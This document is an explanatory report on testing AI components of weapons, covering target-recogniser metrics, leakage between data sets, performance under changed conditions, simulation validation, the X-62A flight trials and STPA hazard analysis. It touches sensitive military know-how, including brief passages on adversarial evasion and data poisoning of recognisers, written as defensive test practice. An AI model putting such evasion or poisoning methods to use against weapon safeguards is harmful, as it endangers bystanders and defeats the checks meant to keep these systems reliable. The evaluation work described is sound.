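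Detectors also have to locate each object by drawing a box around it. Researchers usually score them by average precision (AP), which averages precision over different levels of recall and counts a box as correct only if it overlaps the true box closely enough. The average of AP over all classes of object is called mean average precision (mAP). A model can score low even when it finds the vehicle. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) found that some detectors scored lower because their boxes left out a tank's gun barrel.

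A model is well calibrated if its scores match how often its reports are correct. For example, about 90% of the reports it scores at 0.9 should be correct. To check this, testers group reports with similar scores and count how many in each group are correct. If only 140 of 200 reports with scores near 0.9 are correct, the model is overconfident, and a rule such as "hold fire below 0.9" gives less protection than expected.

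A detection threshold that works in one place may not work in another. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints*, trained a standard detector to find people in aerial photographs of mountains. They set its threshold at one location to allow an average of 0.5 or 1.0 false alarms per image. At new locations, the detector produced 1.7 to 3.4 times as many false alarms as intended.

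### The four sets of data

*DoD Manual 5000.101*, the American manual on operational testing of AI systems, divides recorded data into four sets.

| Set | Purpose | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Adjusting the model's parameters | Developers and government testers |
| Validation | Checking progress during training and tuning the training settings | Developers and government testers |
| Test | Measuring the finished model | Developers and government testers |
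| Independent test | Judging how the model would perform in operations | Government testers only |

Developers and testers share the third set so that both can measure the model the same way. The Department of Defense requires testers to withhold the fourth set. The programme manager and the test organisations appoint a "trusted agent" to help build and maintain the test data. The independent set must include unfamiliar examples and allow for erroneous inputs, and testers should base it on existing scenarios, such as those used in defence planning.

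Testers withhold this set because developers can fit a model to a test set without training on it. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a recogniser that would each be right on 90% of all possible images, and their errors are unrelated. If the developer scores all 20 on the same 500 images, the best will score about 92.5% on average, by luck. Choosing that version and reporting its score overstates its accuracy, even if everyone has acted honestly.

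Withholding the data also makes faults harder to fix, because the developer can't see the failures. But once testers hand over the images the model failed on, those images are no longer independent. A reasonable compromise is to describe the kind of scene that caused the failures without releasing the images. The manual also calls for the independent set to grow over time, which helps replace any images that testers have had to disclose.

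These rules may change. DOT&E, which issued the manual, said in its *2025 Annual Report* that it would re-examine and overhaul its test policy, guidance and manuals.

### Leakage between training and test data

Suppose a camera crew films one tank for ten minutes at 25 frames a second, producing 15,000 images. If the developer shuffles them and sets 20% aside for testing, nearly every test image will closely resemble a training image taken a fraction of a second earlier or later, with the same mud and shadows. The model can score well by matching these near-duplicates, without learning anything that would help it recognise another tank on another day. This is leakage, in which information from the test data reaches the model during training.

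The manual requires that the independent set share no instance with the other sets. If an "instance" is a single image, the independent set can still contain images nearly identical to those in the other sets. The AI guidebook advises testers to check that the sets are statistically similar, but the easiest way to make them similar is to shuffle the images, which puts nearly identical images in different sets.

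Shulman (2026), in *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?*, used artificial data to show how a random split can inflate accuracy. The best possible classifier would have been right about 65% of the time, but each recording had a signature unrelated to the correct answer. When the signature was strong, accuracy was 100% with a random split and about 50%, no better than guessing, when whole recordings were held out for testing. Shulman then tried to distinguish two real drone models by their radio signals. The F1 score fell from 0.74 to 0.46, roughly the level of chance, when the test used only recordings absent from training. A buyer who relied on the 0.74 would have been badly misled, although with just four recordings of each drone, the lower score doesn't prove the task impossible.

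Venkat and Anjali found a similar gap with a small detector that looks for people in thermal images taken from the air. The detector found 32.7% of the people on the dataset's published split and 12.3% when they held out whole blocks of consecutive frames. They treat the comparison as exploratory because they chose some of the detector's settings using frames from the held-out blocks, and they don't attribute the whole gap to leakage. In one release of a different dataset, 66 of the 103 test images were exact copies of training images.

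Testers can find exact copies by comparing files. To find near-copies, they turn each image into a list of numbers that summarises its appearance and look for pairs with similar lists. Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (*Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, 2025) used this method on seven popular datasets and found leakage in all of them, affecting up to 10% of images. One tool in JATIC, the US Defense Department's shared set of test software, searches for both kinds of copy (OpenTeams, *dataeval Cleaning Tutorial*).

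However, a search that finds no matches is weak evidence that there are none. When Ramos and colleagues altered copies, for example by cropping, rotating or recolouring them, their method caught only 16%. They had set it to avoid false matches, so it missed many real ones. Such a search also will not reliably link two photographs of the same tank taken from opposite sides. To find such pairs, testers need to know when and where each image was taken and which individual vehicle it shows. They can then split the data by day, place or vehicle, have the model retrained, and see how far the score falls. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes this approach for two road-mapping datasets that revisit the same places. Performance dropped significantly once researchers kept the training and test locations apart. The safest independent test set is one the testers record themselves,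 at a new site and with different vehicles.

### Performance when conditions change

Even without leakage, a test score applies only to conditions like those in the test set. Several recent studies have measured how much performance falls when the conditions change.

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a recogniser on radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle on sandstone or bare soil, then tested it on images of them in factory, urban and woodland scenes. Another experiment varied the radar's downward viewing angle but kept the number of training images fixed.

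In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), Stein, Eker and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of uncamouflaged military vehicle. They tested it on 190 photographs of seven of these types without camouflage and on 303 photographs of the same seven types under foliage, netting or camouflage designed to work against several kinds of sensor.

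In *Multiple Distribution Shift*, Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025) used a simulator to produce aerial views of a city. They trained a detector on 1,000 clear-weather images and tested it on three sets of 1,000 images with mixtures of rain, snow, fog, dust and falling leaves.

| Study | What changed | Measure | Familiar conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaya | Surroundings | Accuracy | 96.8% | 22.8% |
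| Shaya | Radar angle, by 15° | Accuracy | 83–89% | 57% |
| Shaya | Radar angle, by 45° | Accuracy | 83–89% | 26% |
| Stein and colleagues | Camouflage | mAP | 86.6 | 56.8 |
| Ngu and colleagues | Weather (worst of three sets) | Precision | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Ngu and colleagues | Weather (worst of three sets) | Recall | 0.62 | 0.14 |

These figures don't predict the performance of any particular weapon. The researchers chose difficult changes in conditions and mostly used small training sets, and a military developer may have far more data. But in each study, a tester who used only conditions like those in the training data would have missed the drop in performance.

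In Shaya's experiment on angles, accuracy depended mainly on the gap between the test angle and the nearest training angle. Spreading the same number of training images over more angles didn't help. The angle of a weapon's own radar is usually known, so Shaya proposes passing the image to a human analyst when the gap is large. Part of the loss of accuracy in new surroundings came from the model's reliance on the background, which needs separate tests.

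A change in conditions can make a detector miss targets or report false ones. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) tested drone detectors on pairs of synthetic scenes that differed only in weather. Snow lowered mAP by 8.2 to 12.2 points, depending on how closely the predicted boxes had to match the true ones, and most of the additional errors were missed drones. In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026), the false detection rate on one dataset rose from 0.030 to 0.760 when the detector had been trained on other data. Testers should report the two kinds of error separately, because a missed target may cause the mission to fail, while a false detection could lead the weapon to attack bystanders.

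Publicly available detectors do poorly on military scenes. Liezenga and colleagues tested eight families of detectors on 3,316 video frames from a French military site and a Norwegian test facility. The recordings were new and private, so no public model could have trained on them. The models only had to find people and vehicles and didn't have to distinguish a tank from a car. The best reached an average precision of 29.3%, and under a stricter scoring rule none reached 10% on small objects seen from the air. The researchers conclude that training on military data is still crucial. That is plausible, but the study doesn't show how much such training would help, because they didn't test a model trained on military data.

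### Unfamiliar, degraded and hostile inputs

A model trained to identify 15 types of vehicle may have no output for any other type. Testers therefore run it on objects that were absent from its training data and count how often it rejects them as unknown. They also count how often it rejects types it was trained on, because a model that rejected everything would pass the first test.

Gaps in training data can be hard to notice. Another of Shaya's experiments trained a network on radar images of 30 vehicle types at two angles and ten types at only one of them. When tested on those ten at the other angle, 45° away, the network classified only 9% of the images correctly and labelled 89.5% as one of the other 30 types. When none of the 40 types had training images at that angle, it classified 22.4% correctly, so adding images of most types made it less accurate on the rest. It scored 68.6% on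 the 30 better-covered types, and a tester who checked only those would have thought it fairly accurate at that angle.

To test a model on degraded images, testers take images it handles well and add increasing amounts of blur, noise, haze or obstruction. Since every altered image has an intact original, they can attribute any change in the model's answer to the alteration. Plotting recall against the amount of degradation shows whether performance declines gradually or collapses at some point. OpenTeams' *Using JATIC tools* lists a toolkit that generates realistic degradations. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) covered parts of images of 18 types of military vehicle in five ways, some with one solid patch and others with scattered pieces.

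An enemy may also design inputs to mislead the model, which the manual calls evasion. To test for this, specialists try to make the model give wrong answers while working within the limits a real opponent would face. Testers report the worst result as well as the average. Success on stored images may exaggerate the danger, because a change made in software may not work on a real vehicle seen from a distance through dust. But if the specialists fail, a more skilful opponent might still succeed. Specialists can usually search more thoroughly if they can examine the model's parameters, so testers should record how much access the specialists had.

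In data poisoning, someone tampers with the data used to train or test the model. High test scores don't rule it out, since the tampering may affect only inputs missing from the test set. Testers can trace where the data came from, have other people relabel a sample, and look for unusual clusters of images. These checks also find accidental errors such as wrong labels. They may also reveal that one object appears far too often in the training data, which can lead a model to report it where it isn't present. The AI guidebook calls this "giraffing", after models that report giraffes in pictures that have none.

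### Scarce data and synthetic images

Images of an enemy's equipment are often hard to get, especially of new or camouflaged vehicles. Stein and colleagues had 24 training photographs of each vehicle type and could find pictures of camouflaged examples of only seven of the 15 types. The shortage affects testers as much as developers, because an image used for training cannot also be used in the independent test set.

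Developers can fill gaps with synthetic images from simulators or image generators. The TNO researchers used an image generator to add camouflage to their training photographs, which raised the detector's mAP on real camouflaged vehicles from 56.8 to 69.9. Drawing black bars across the photographs instead raised it to 62.6, so part of the gain came from training on partly hidden vehicles. In *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) used generated images to prepare detectors for aerial views of new regions, and improved AP by 4 to 23% over training on the original region alone.

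Synthetic images help less when the generator can't depict the real object accurately. The generator in the TNO study produced unconvincing versions of the multi-sensor camouflage, and the score on real examples fell from 75.4 to 70.9, though results varied by several points between training runs. Adapting the generator with 14 pairs of images raised the score to 76.5. According to *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025), models trained on simulated radar images also generalise poorly to real measurements, partly because simulators simplify the physics.

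The manual allows synthetic images in the independent set too, but test plans have to identify them. Testers should score real and synthetic images separately. If the same simulator produced both the training and test images, a model could score well by learning the simulator's quirks, much as it can learn the signature of a recording. Testers can check for this directly only with real images, even if they have just a few dozen.

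### Fitting the model onto the weapon's processor

Developers usually train models on large computers, but a missile or small drone has little room, power or cooling for a processor, so developers may compress the model, for example by storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of 32. A model with 100 million parameters then takes up 100 megabytes instead of 400. Rounding the parameters slightly changes the model's scores, which can change its answer when a score is close to a threshold.

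The compressed model is in effect a new frozen model, and the manual requires testers to consider how compression or conversion affects the model. They can run the same images through both versions, ideally on the weapon's own processor, and inspect every image the two label differently. A small drop in average accuracy can hide a serious loss. If accuracy falls by half a percentage point on 10,000 images, the compressed model gets a net 50 more wrong. That may not matter if the errors are spread evenly, but it would be serious if 40 of them were ambulances labelled as military trucks.

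Some developers start with a very small model instead, which can reduce accuracy far more. Venkat and Anjali compared a detector of 46,000 parameters with a standard one of 2.6 million on thermal images. The small detector found 10.4% of people. The standard one found 54.5% and raised slightly fewer false alarms, but needed about eleven times as much arithmetic per image.

### What testers need from the developer

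Many of these checks are impossible without the developer's help. Testers can't search for leakage without the training data, or choose unfamiliar examples without knowing what is familiar. The manual tells test organisations to work with the programme manager on contracts that give them access to:

- the training and validation data
- the model itself, including its structure and parameters
- the settings and methods used in training
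- the developer's computing environment and records of changes

It also calls for two kinds of summary document. A data card describes where a dataset came from, how people collected and labelled it, and what it is for. A model card describes a model's intended uses, limits and measured performance in various conditions. Testers should also ask what quantity the model was trained to optimise, since a model trained to maximise average accuracy may do badly on the rare scenes that matter most.

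If the contract doesn't secure access to the model, testers may be unable to run it separately from the weapon. They then have to infer its weaknesses from the behaviour of the whole system. For such cases, the Department of Defense recommends looking for typical failures of learned components, such as sensitivity to small changes, and relying more on simulation. Testing this way takes longer and reveals less, because a wrong engagement could come from the camera, the recogniser or the software that acts on the recogniser's output.

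Contractors reasonably object to sharing their data and training methods, which may be worth more than the contract and which they don't want competitors to get. The AI guidebook suggests inviting bids with different levels of access, so that the buyer can compare the higher price of more access with the cost of the additional testing needed without it. Testers could also accept numerical fingerprints of the training images instead of the images themselves, along with the date, place and vehicle for each one. These would be enough for many leakage checks, but not for finding wrong labels.

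Access is likely to be harder to buy after the contract is signed, when the government has less bargaining power. Programme offices could learn from one another's mistakes, but the Defense Department was not yet systematically collecting lessons from its AI purchases, according to a GAO report described in Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*.

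## Moving from simulation to live trials

Testers can use stored images to check whether a recogniser labels a scene correctly, but not to see what happens after the weapon acts on the label. If a drone turns towards a truck, its next image depends on that turn, and a recording from another flight path won't contain that image. Testers therefore need a simulator, a program that calculates how the scene changes in response to the weapon's actions and feeds the result back to the weapon's software.

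### Why testers simulate most runs

One simulator working at normal speed needs about two weeks to complete 10,000 two-minute attack runs, and a hundred copies need a little over three hours. On a range, every run requires an aircraft, a crew, reserved airspace and suitable weather. A simulator can also place a school bus beside the target or fire a missile at the aircraft without endangering anyone.

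Running the simulator faster than real time saves more time, but it can distort the results. The Department of Defense warns in its autonomy guidebook that some decision software works properly only at normal speed. It recommends running the weapon's exact software in the simulator where practical, which is another reason to secure access to that software in the contract. It also prefers government-owned simulators, to keep the evaluation separate from the developer's interests. Even then, it says simulation should complement live testing, not replace it.

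Military testers classify simulations by which parts are real. In a constructive simulation, both the people and their equipment are computer models. In a virtual simulation, real people operate simulated equipment, as a pilot does in a ground-based cockpit. Live, virtual and constructive testing combines both kinds with real forces, so a real aircraft can try to escape a simulated missile.

### Validating a simulator

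Testers validate a simulator by checking that it matches reality closely enough for a particular use. A simulator that accurately predicts an aircraft's turns may still draw camouflage badly, so it would be useful for testing manoeuvres but would give misleading results about recognition. Testers therefore have to specify the use precisely, such as predicting to within 200 metres how far away a drone will first detect an uncamouflaged truck in daylight.

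The testers write down the simulator's predictions and the acceptable error before they fly. After each flight, they enter the measured wind, starting position and target movement into the simulator and run it again. Otherwise a mismatch might only mean that the wind was stronger than forecast.

A simulator can match the average result of live trials but get the spread badly wrong, so the Department of Defense advises testers to compare both. Suppose a drone has to detect a truck from at least 1.5 kilometres away to have time to attack it. It first detects the truck at an average of 2 kilometres both in simulation and in flight, but the standard deviation is 0.2 kilometres in simulation and 0.4 kilometres in flight. If the distances follow a normal distribution, the drone detects the truck too late in 0.6% of simulated runs but in about 11% of flights.

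Pass-or-fail results are a weak check on a simulator. If a simulator predicts that a drone will succeed 95% of the time, 18 successes in 20 live flights are consistent with that prediction, but a drone with a true success rate of 80% would do at least that well about 21% of the time. Checking the simulator against measured quantities, such as detection distance, takes fewer flights, as it does in designed experiments.

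Engineers often use results from live flights to adjust a simulator, and those flights can't then serve as an independent check on it. They need to hold some flights back for that check, just as they keep test data out of training. A simulator that matches live flights in daylight has given little reason to trust it at night, and engineers need to compare it with live flights again after adding a new sensor or changing the airframe.

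### Randomising conditions and searching for failures

Domain randomisation varies the simulated world during training so that the model is less likely to rely on the simulator's quirks. For each run, the program draws values at random from chosen ranges, for example a wind of 0 to 12 metres a second and a control delay of 20 to 120 milliseconds. It can also vary light, terrain and sensor noise. A model that copes with many slightly different simulated aircraft is more likely to cope with the real one.

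Developers use this method in training, and testers can use it to generate trials. But if both use the same ranges, the test only covers the kinds of variation the model was trained on. Testers should extend the ranges and include conditions the developer didn't choose. They also need to know which values are realistic, so they don't waste time on failures in impossible conditions.

Randomly chosen scenarios seldom combine several extreme values. If a drone fails only when wind, delay and sensor noise are all in the worst tenth of their ranges, one random run in a thousand will show the fault. An automated search can find such cases sooner because it uses earlier results to choose the next scenarios.

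The simplest search is for the boundary between success and failure. If a recogniser finds a truck when the sun is 40° above the horizon and misses it at 10°, the program tries 25° and then keeps halving the interval that contains the change. Five runs narrow the interval to less than one degree. When many factors vary, the program first runs a well-spread set of scenes and fits a fast approximation to the results. It then picks new scenes where the approximation changes steeply or is uncertain, runs them in the full simulator and updates the approximation. Other programs look for outliers, which are results far from the rest.

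A simulated search for the conditions where the weapon starts to fail can stop at one boundary and miss other failures elsewhere, so it should start from many different scenes. It can also find faults in the simulator instead of the weapon, such as a shadow drawn in the wrong place. The Department of Defense suggests using the boundaries to choose which conditions to test live. A few flights near a predicted boundary check the simulator where an error would matter most, and they are more informative than the same number in easy conditions.

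### Moving up in steps

Testers can move from a simple simulation to a live trial of the finished weapon by replacing simulated parts with real ones a few at a time.

| Step | What is real | What testers can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Low-fidelity simulation | Little beyond the trained model | Which candidates are worth keeping |
| High-fidelity simulation | The weapon's software | Whether it copes with realistic motion and sensor errors |
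| Hardware in the loop | The software and the weapon's processor | Whether it runs fast enough with real delays |
| Surrogate platform | The software in a different, well-understood vehicle | Whether it copes with real air or ground |
| Real system, simulated opponents | The whole weapon | Whether its parts work together |

A system should move from one test step to the next only if it meets the performance requirement and its results match the predictions from the previous step, within limits that the testers set beforehand. If a drone turns much faster in flight than in simulation, the testers should find out why, even if the faster turn helps it. They can then correct the simulator and repeat the earlier runs that the error affected.

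A surrogate platform is a vehicle that carries the software before the intended vehicle is ready or before testers are willing to risk it. The Department of Defense describes a progression from a small drone such as the TigerShark to a modified fighter, the X-62A, and says that even a foam hobby aircraft can supply useful flight data. The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that can imitate the flight characteristics of other aircraft, including the MQ-20 drone, according to AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory. But a small drone may not have room for the intended processor, and software that behaves well in one airframe may not do so in another.

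Replacing one part at a time also makes failures easier to explain. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes an interceptor that had trouble in its first live flights against a moving aircraft. The researchers couldn't tell whether the trained controller was at fault or the vision system was losing the target. They replaced the real target with a virtual one, using software to supply its position, and flew six engagements with the virtual target stationary and eight with it moving. The controller could intercept the virtual target, which suggested that the vision system was the main problem.

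Those flights also exposed differences from training. Simulated engagements ended when the interceptor reached its target, but in live flights it kept going and sometimes manoeuvred violently to get the target back in view. Earlier flights had supplied data 10 to 20 times a second, whereas training had used 40 to 50. The researchers suspected a poor estimate of the target's position partly explained what they saw, but they couldn't confirm this because they hadn't recorded the estimate.

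### Have Remy

Have Remy, a US Air Force project on evading missiles, went through most of these steps. Students at the Air Force Test Pilot School worked on it in 2025 with Skunk Works, Lockheed Martin's advanced projects division. It is named after the rat in the film *Ratatouille* who controls a cook's movements (Defense One, *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile*, 2026).

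Lockheed Martin developed dozens of agents (trained programs that could fly the aircraft). Participants told Aerospace America that engineers put the agents through simplified evasion scenarios with randomised conditions. Training used billions of simulated missions, according to Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026). The best agents advanced to medium-fidelity and then high-fidelity simulation. In the last stage before flight, students sat in a simulator cockpit and watched the agents perform the manoeuvres they expected to see in the air.

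The team chose at least five agents for about half a dozen flights over Edwards Air Force Base in California in autumn 2025. Students loaded the agents onto a tablet and connected it to the X-62A. After taking off manually, the two-person crew selected a scenario and an agent and pressed "go". The agent then flew the jet against a simulated missile until the jet dodged it, was hit or exceeded the safety limits. The crew then took over and either set up another run or landed. Lockheed counts more than 100 test points across the flights.

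Most of the manoeuvres were familiar, such as rolling upside down and pulling, or weaving from side to side. But Captain Young Wu, a fighter pilot on the project, did not recognise some as traditional missile evasion. In one run, an agent turned left by banking right and pushing the nose away, where a pilot would normally bank left and pull. The push produced negative g, and First Lieutenant James Wang, a flight test engineer, recalled floating out of the seat before the aircraft dived.

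An agent that makes an odd manoeuvre in flight might have done the same in simulation, so testers have to compare the flown path with a simulated run from the same starting point to tell whether the simulator was wrong. Lockheed says students gave feedback on algorithms that monitor how closely an agent reproduces its simulated performance, but its account gives no figures for the match. The students watched from a simulator cockpit on the ground, which couldn't have shown them what sustained negative g does to a crew.

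The team wanted to find out whether agents trained in simple, randomised simulations would still behave as intended in a real aircraft, not whether they could escape every missile, which was impossible in some scenarios. Wu, Wang and Matthew Beard, a Lockheed manager, all concluded that the agents did behave as intended. That is encouraging, but all three worked on the project, and without published measurements outsiders can't judge how closely the flights matched the simulations.

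Lockheed says its engineers could recreate an agent's flight behaviour in simulation, correct the software and send an update to the aircraft within hours. The Aviationist (2026) points out that the company's account leaves the order of training and flying unclear. If later agents benefited from earlier flights, their good results show that the correction process worked, but are weaker evidence that simulation alone would have prepared the agents for flight.

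The X-62A moved closer to operational conditions in April 2026, when an agent used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a real T-38 jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights but not the number of attempts, so readers can't calculate a success rate.

### Differences in the Air Combat Evolution flights

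DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, had earlier flown trained agents on the X-62A in its Air Combat Evolution programme, which used dogfighting to study trust in AI. In August 2020, an agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. Agents from four organisations flew the X-62A in December 2022. The programme had planned to test them in smaller aircraft first, but DARPA (2023) says that using the X-62A let it skip that step and save a year or more.

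After those flights, programme manager Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", in a DARPA release republished by Space War as *ACE program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The release doesn't identify the differences. Defense One (2024) reports that after 21 flights Hefron still saw gaps between simulated and real-world tests, but it quotes no figures.

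Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those 21 flights. Some of the changes may have had causes other than simulator errors, but they mean that the flights were not 21 tests of one finished system. The team also built up to the difficult encounters, flying defensive manoeuvres before nose-to-nose engagements with a crewed F-16, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other.

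These live dogfights still simplified the agent's task by giving it its opponent's state directly, in what could be fewer than 100 numbers, so it didn't have to find the other aircraft with its own sensors. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) describes the sensor problems this left out, including infrared cameras that lose a target against the sky and false warnings from radar receivers. The flights were designed to test whether an agent could fly the aircraft in a fight, not whether it could find an enemy, and the infrared trial of 2026 addressed only part of the problem of finding one.

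### What the Mojave exercise revealed

The X-62A flights had specialist crews and a well-equipped base. In July 2026, the US Army gave new equipment to ordinary soldiers in a ten-day exercise called Project Convergence Capstone 6, at Fort Irwin in the Mojave desert. Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise* reports that nearly 10,000 troops from five countries took part and tested more than 90 technologies, concepts and formations. An American regiment played the enemy and could choose its own tactics.

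Heat caused some of the clearest failures. A sergeant told DefenseScoop that Anduril's Bolt-M attack drone overheated if it hovered too long while searching for targets (*More reach, more to carry, more to learn*, 2026). According to Minval, an Azerbaijani news site, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that servers overheated and drained batteries would not recharge in temperatures of nearly 43°C. Another drone took about ten minutes to get into the air after a long wait for its battery to charge.

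Starlink satellite terminals slowed down in the desert heat, and soldiers cooled the antennas with T-shirts soaked in ice water. Spider's Web's *Starlink przegrzał się na pustyni. Ratowali internet mokrą koszulką* (2026) notes that an antenna in full sun can become much hotter than the air around it. A laboratory with a heat chamber and strong lamps could have found at least some of these faults at less cost than a desert exercise, but testers have to plan for the sun as well as the air temperature.

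Wind and terrain caused trouble too. Desert ridges blocked radio links, and scouts sometimes had to carry an antenna uphill to regain contact, which could have given away their position. Jamming disturbed the video until the drones flew higher. Before one demonstration flight, a soldier had to wipe fine dust off a drone's lens. Planners could easily forget to list dust as a factor.

Some of the poor results are harder to interpret. Anduril lists the Bolt-M's range at more than 12 miles, but one operator had flown it less than half that far. Heat, lost links and shared airspace limited flights, and soldiers also chose short flights so they could practise more often. The exercise therefore didn't measure the drone's maximum range.

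The Army kept manufacturers out of the training area so that soldiers would have to solve problems themselves. A spokesperson for Teledyne, which makes another of the drones, said this made it hard to separate operator error from equipment faults, and that operators had received little training. Army evaluators compared soldiers' complaints about the command network with the network's digital records to find the causes. This seems the right approach for drones too.

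Some tests succeeded. A Shadow drone stayed online when the opposing force tried to disrupt its connection, and a water-cooled drone worked both day and night. Military leaders judged the new command network effective, according to Axios' *Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert* (2026).

The exercise revealed little about the accuracy of learned components because soldiers generally identified targets themselves from the video, although some drones could track targets automatically. Still, a recogniser depends on the equipment around it. If heat slows the processor or dust covers the camera lens, it may miss a vehicle that it recognised in every recorded image.

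The exercise also used simulation. *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* (Borgeson, 2026) describes how more than 100 people ran a network that linked the troops to computer-generated units, including neighbouring divisions and a larger enemy force. The simulated units sent messages that loaded the command network as a bigger battle would, and the team could increase the traffic as needed. The Army could afford that scale only in software, but the simulation couldn't make a real antenna overheat. The team was still working on better models of poor and interrupted communications.

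### Which conclusions need live evidence

A failure in simulation can be useful even when the simulator is imperfect. If a simulated drone attacks an ambulance, engineers can investigate that scene and look for the same error in real images. A success is weaker evidence, because the simulator may have left out whatever would have caused a failure.

Simulation also works well for comparing two versions of a model. Testers can run both on the same 10,000 scenes, and many of the simulator's errors will affect them equally. The version that does better in simulation is therefore likely to do better in flight, unless it has learned to exploit a flaw in the simulator. Estimating how often either version will fail in the field is harder, because the estimate's accuracy depends on how closely simulated results have matched live results in the same conditions.

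Testers need live trials to find effects that nobody thought to model. Testers also need these trials to show that the real sensors, processor, radio links and vehicle work together, and that ordinary users can keep them working. The trials need not cover every condition, but they should include the hardest ones that the range can safely provide.

Some claims still depend on simulation even after a live flight. In Have Remy, a real aircraft flew against a simulated missile. If the simulated missile turned more slowly than a real one, an agent could learn to evade it in training and evade it again in flight without the trial exposing the error. The flights are direct evidence of how the agents handled the aircraft. To support a claim that an agent could escape a real missile, testers would also have to validate the missile model against measurements from real firings.

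## Finding the hazards before a live trial

Live trials put real aircraft, boats and guns near people, so the test team first does a hazard analysis, a structured search for ways the trial could injure someone or destroy property. Older methods look for parts that could break. They remain useful but tend to miss accidents in which every part works as intended, and a learned component can cause such accidents.

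### Accidents in which nothing breaks

In failure modes and effects analysis, engineers list the parts of a system, how each could fail and what would follow. In fault tree analysis, they start with an accident and work back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. When engineers estimate how likely these failures are, they usually treat them as independent. Suppose an aircraft battery vents hot gas once in 10 million flight hours, and the system that removes smoke fails one time in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, smoke would reach the cabin this way once in 10 billion flight hours.

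The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) shows how such a calculation can mislead. A manufacturer had estimated that its aircraft batteries would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. Valves should have directed the smoke out of the aircraft, but the battery fault also shut down the unit that powered the smoke-removal system.

A list of failures would include a faulty battery, but it would miss another of their examples, in which the pilot followed instructions and the software and missile worked as designed. Some Navy aircraft were ferrying missiles, and one pilot had orders to carry out a test by aiming at the aircraft in front and firing a dummy missile. Apparently nobody knew that the software would substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired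 a live missile from a better position.

Leveson and Thomas teach a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts work out what commands each person and program can give, when each command would be dangerous, and why it might be given anyway, which can happen for many reasons besides a broken part.

STPA is useful for learned components because analysts don't need to know how often a component fails or how it works inside, only which commands it can give. Leveson and Thomas also report that, in all the comparisons made so far, STPA found every accident scenario that older methods found, and many more. This claim deserves some caution because they are promoting their own method, and some of the comparisons come from workshops for its users.

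### From losses to a control diagram

The analysis has four steps. Analysts first list the losses that the people involved want to prevent, such as a death, a destroyed aircraft or a failed mission, and then list the hazards. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under worst-case outside conditions. Two aircraft flying too close together is a hazard, while a hydraulic leak is only a possible cause of one. Analysts who start with leaks are likely to overlook other causes.

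Leveson and Thomas advise keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards. Analysts can turn each hazard into a safety constraint by reversing it, for example "aircraft must stay a minimum distance apart". They can also add a constraint for what must happen if the hazard occurs anyway, such as detecting the lost separation and preventing a collision.

In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who and what controls the system. The people with the most authority go at the top and the physical machine goes at the bottom. Downward arrows show commands, and upward arrows show feedback, such as speed or fuel level.

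In STPA, each controller has rules for deciding what to do and a process model, which is its picture of the current situation. A pilot's process model is what the pilot believes about the situation. In ordinary software, it is a set of stored values, such as altitude or whether the wheels are on the ground. Analysts can seldom read the rules or the process model in a neural network, so they often treat the network as a black box.

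*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as the result of a faulty control loop. As the spacecraft's legs unfolded, the vibration made its sensors signal a touchdown. The software registered a landing and switched off the descent engines while the lander was still 40 metres up. Engineers had expected the false signals, but nobody had put them in the software requirements.

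Sometimes drawing the diagram alone reveals a problem, such as an operator who has to decide when to intervene but receives none of the necessary information, or two controllers that can send conflicting commands to the same machine. But the diagram generally leaves out distances and physical layout, so for a live trial the team also needs a map showing where people will stand and what the weapon could reach if control fails.

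### Dangerous commands and their causes

In the third step of STPA, the analysts identify unsafe control actions by considering four ways each command could create a hazard. Leveson and Thomas use an airliner's automatic wheel brakes as an example.

| What could go wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give a command that the situation requires | The system doesn't brake after landing |
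| The controller gives a command that is dangerous in the situation | The system brakes during a normal take-off |
| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The system starts braking too long after touchdown |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | The system releases the brakes before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed |

Leveson and Thomas say these four categories cover every possibility, but analysts may still not think of every situation in which a command would be dangerous.

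Each entry on the list has to state the situation in which a command is dangerous, such as "the system brakes during a normal take-off", so that engineers know what to prevent. "The system brakes and causes a collision" gives the result but not the situation. The analysts keep an entry even when a backup exists, because the backup might not work and the engineers would want to prevent the dangerous command in any case.

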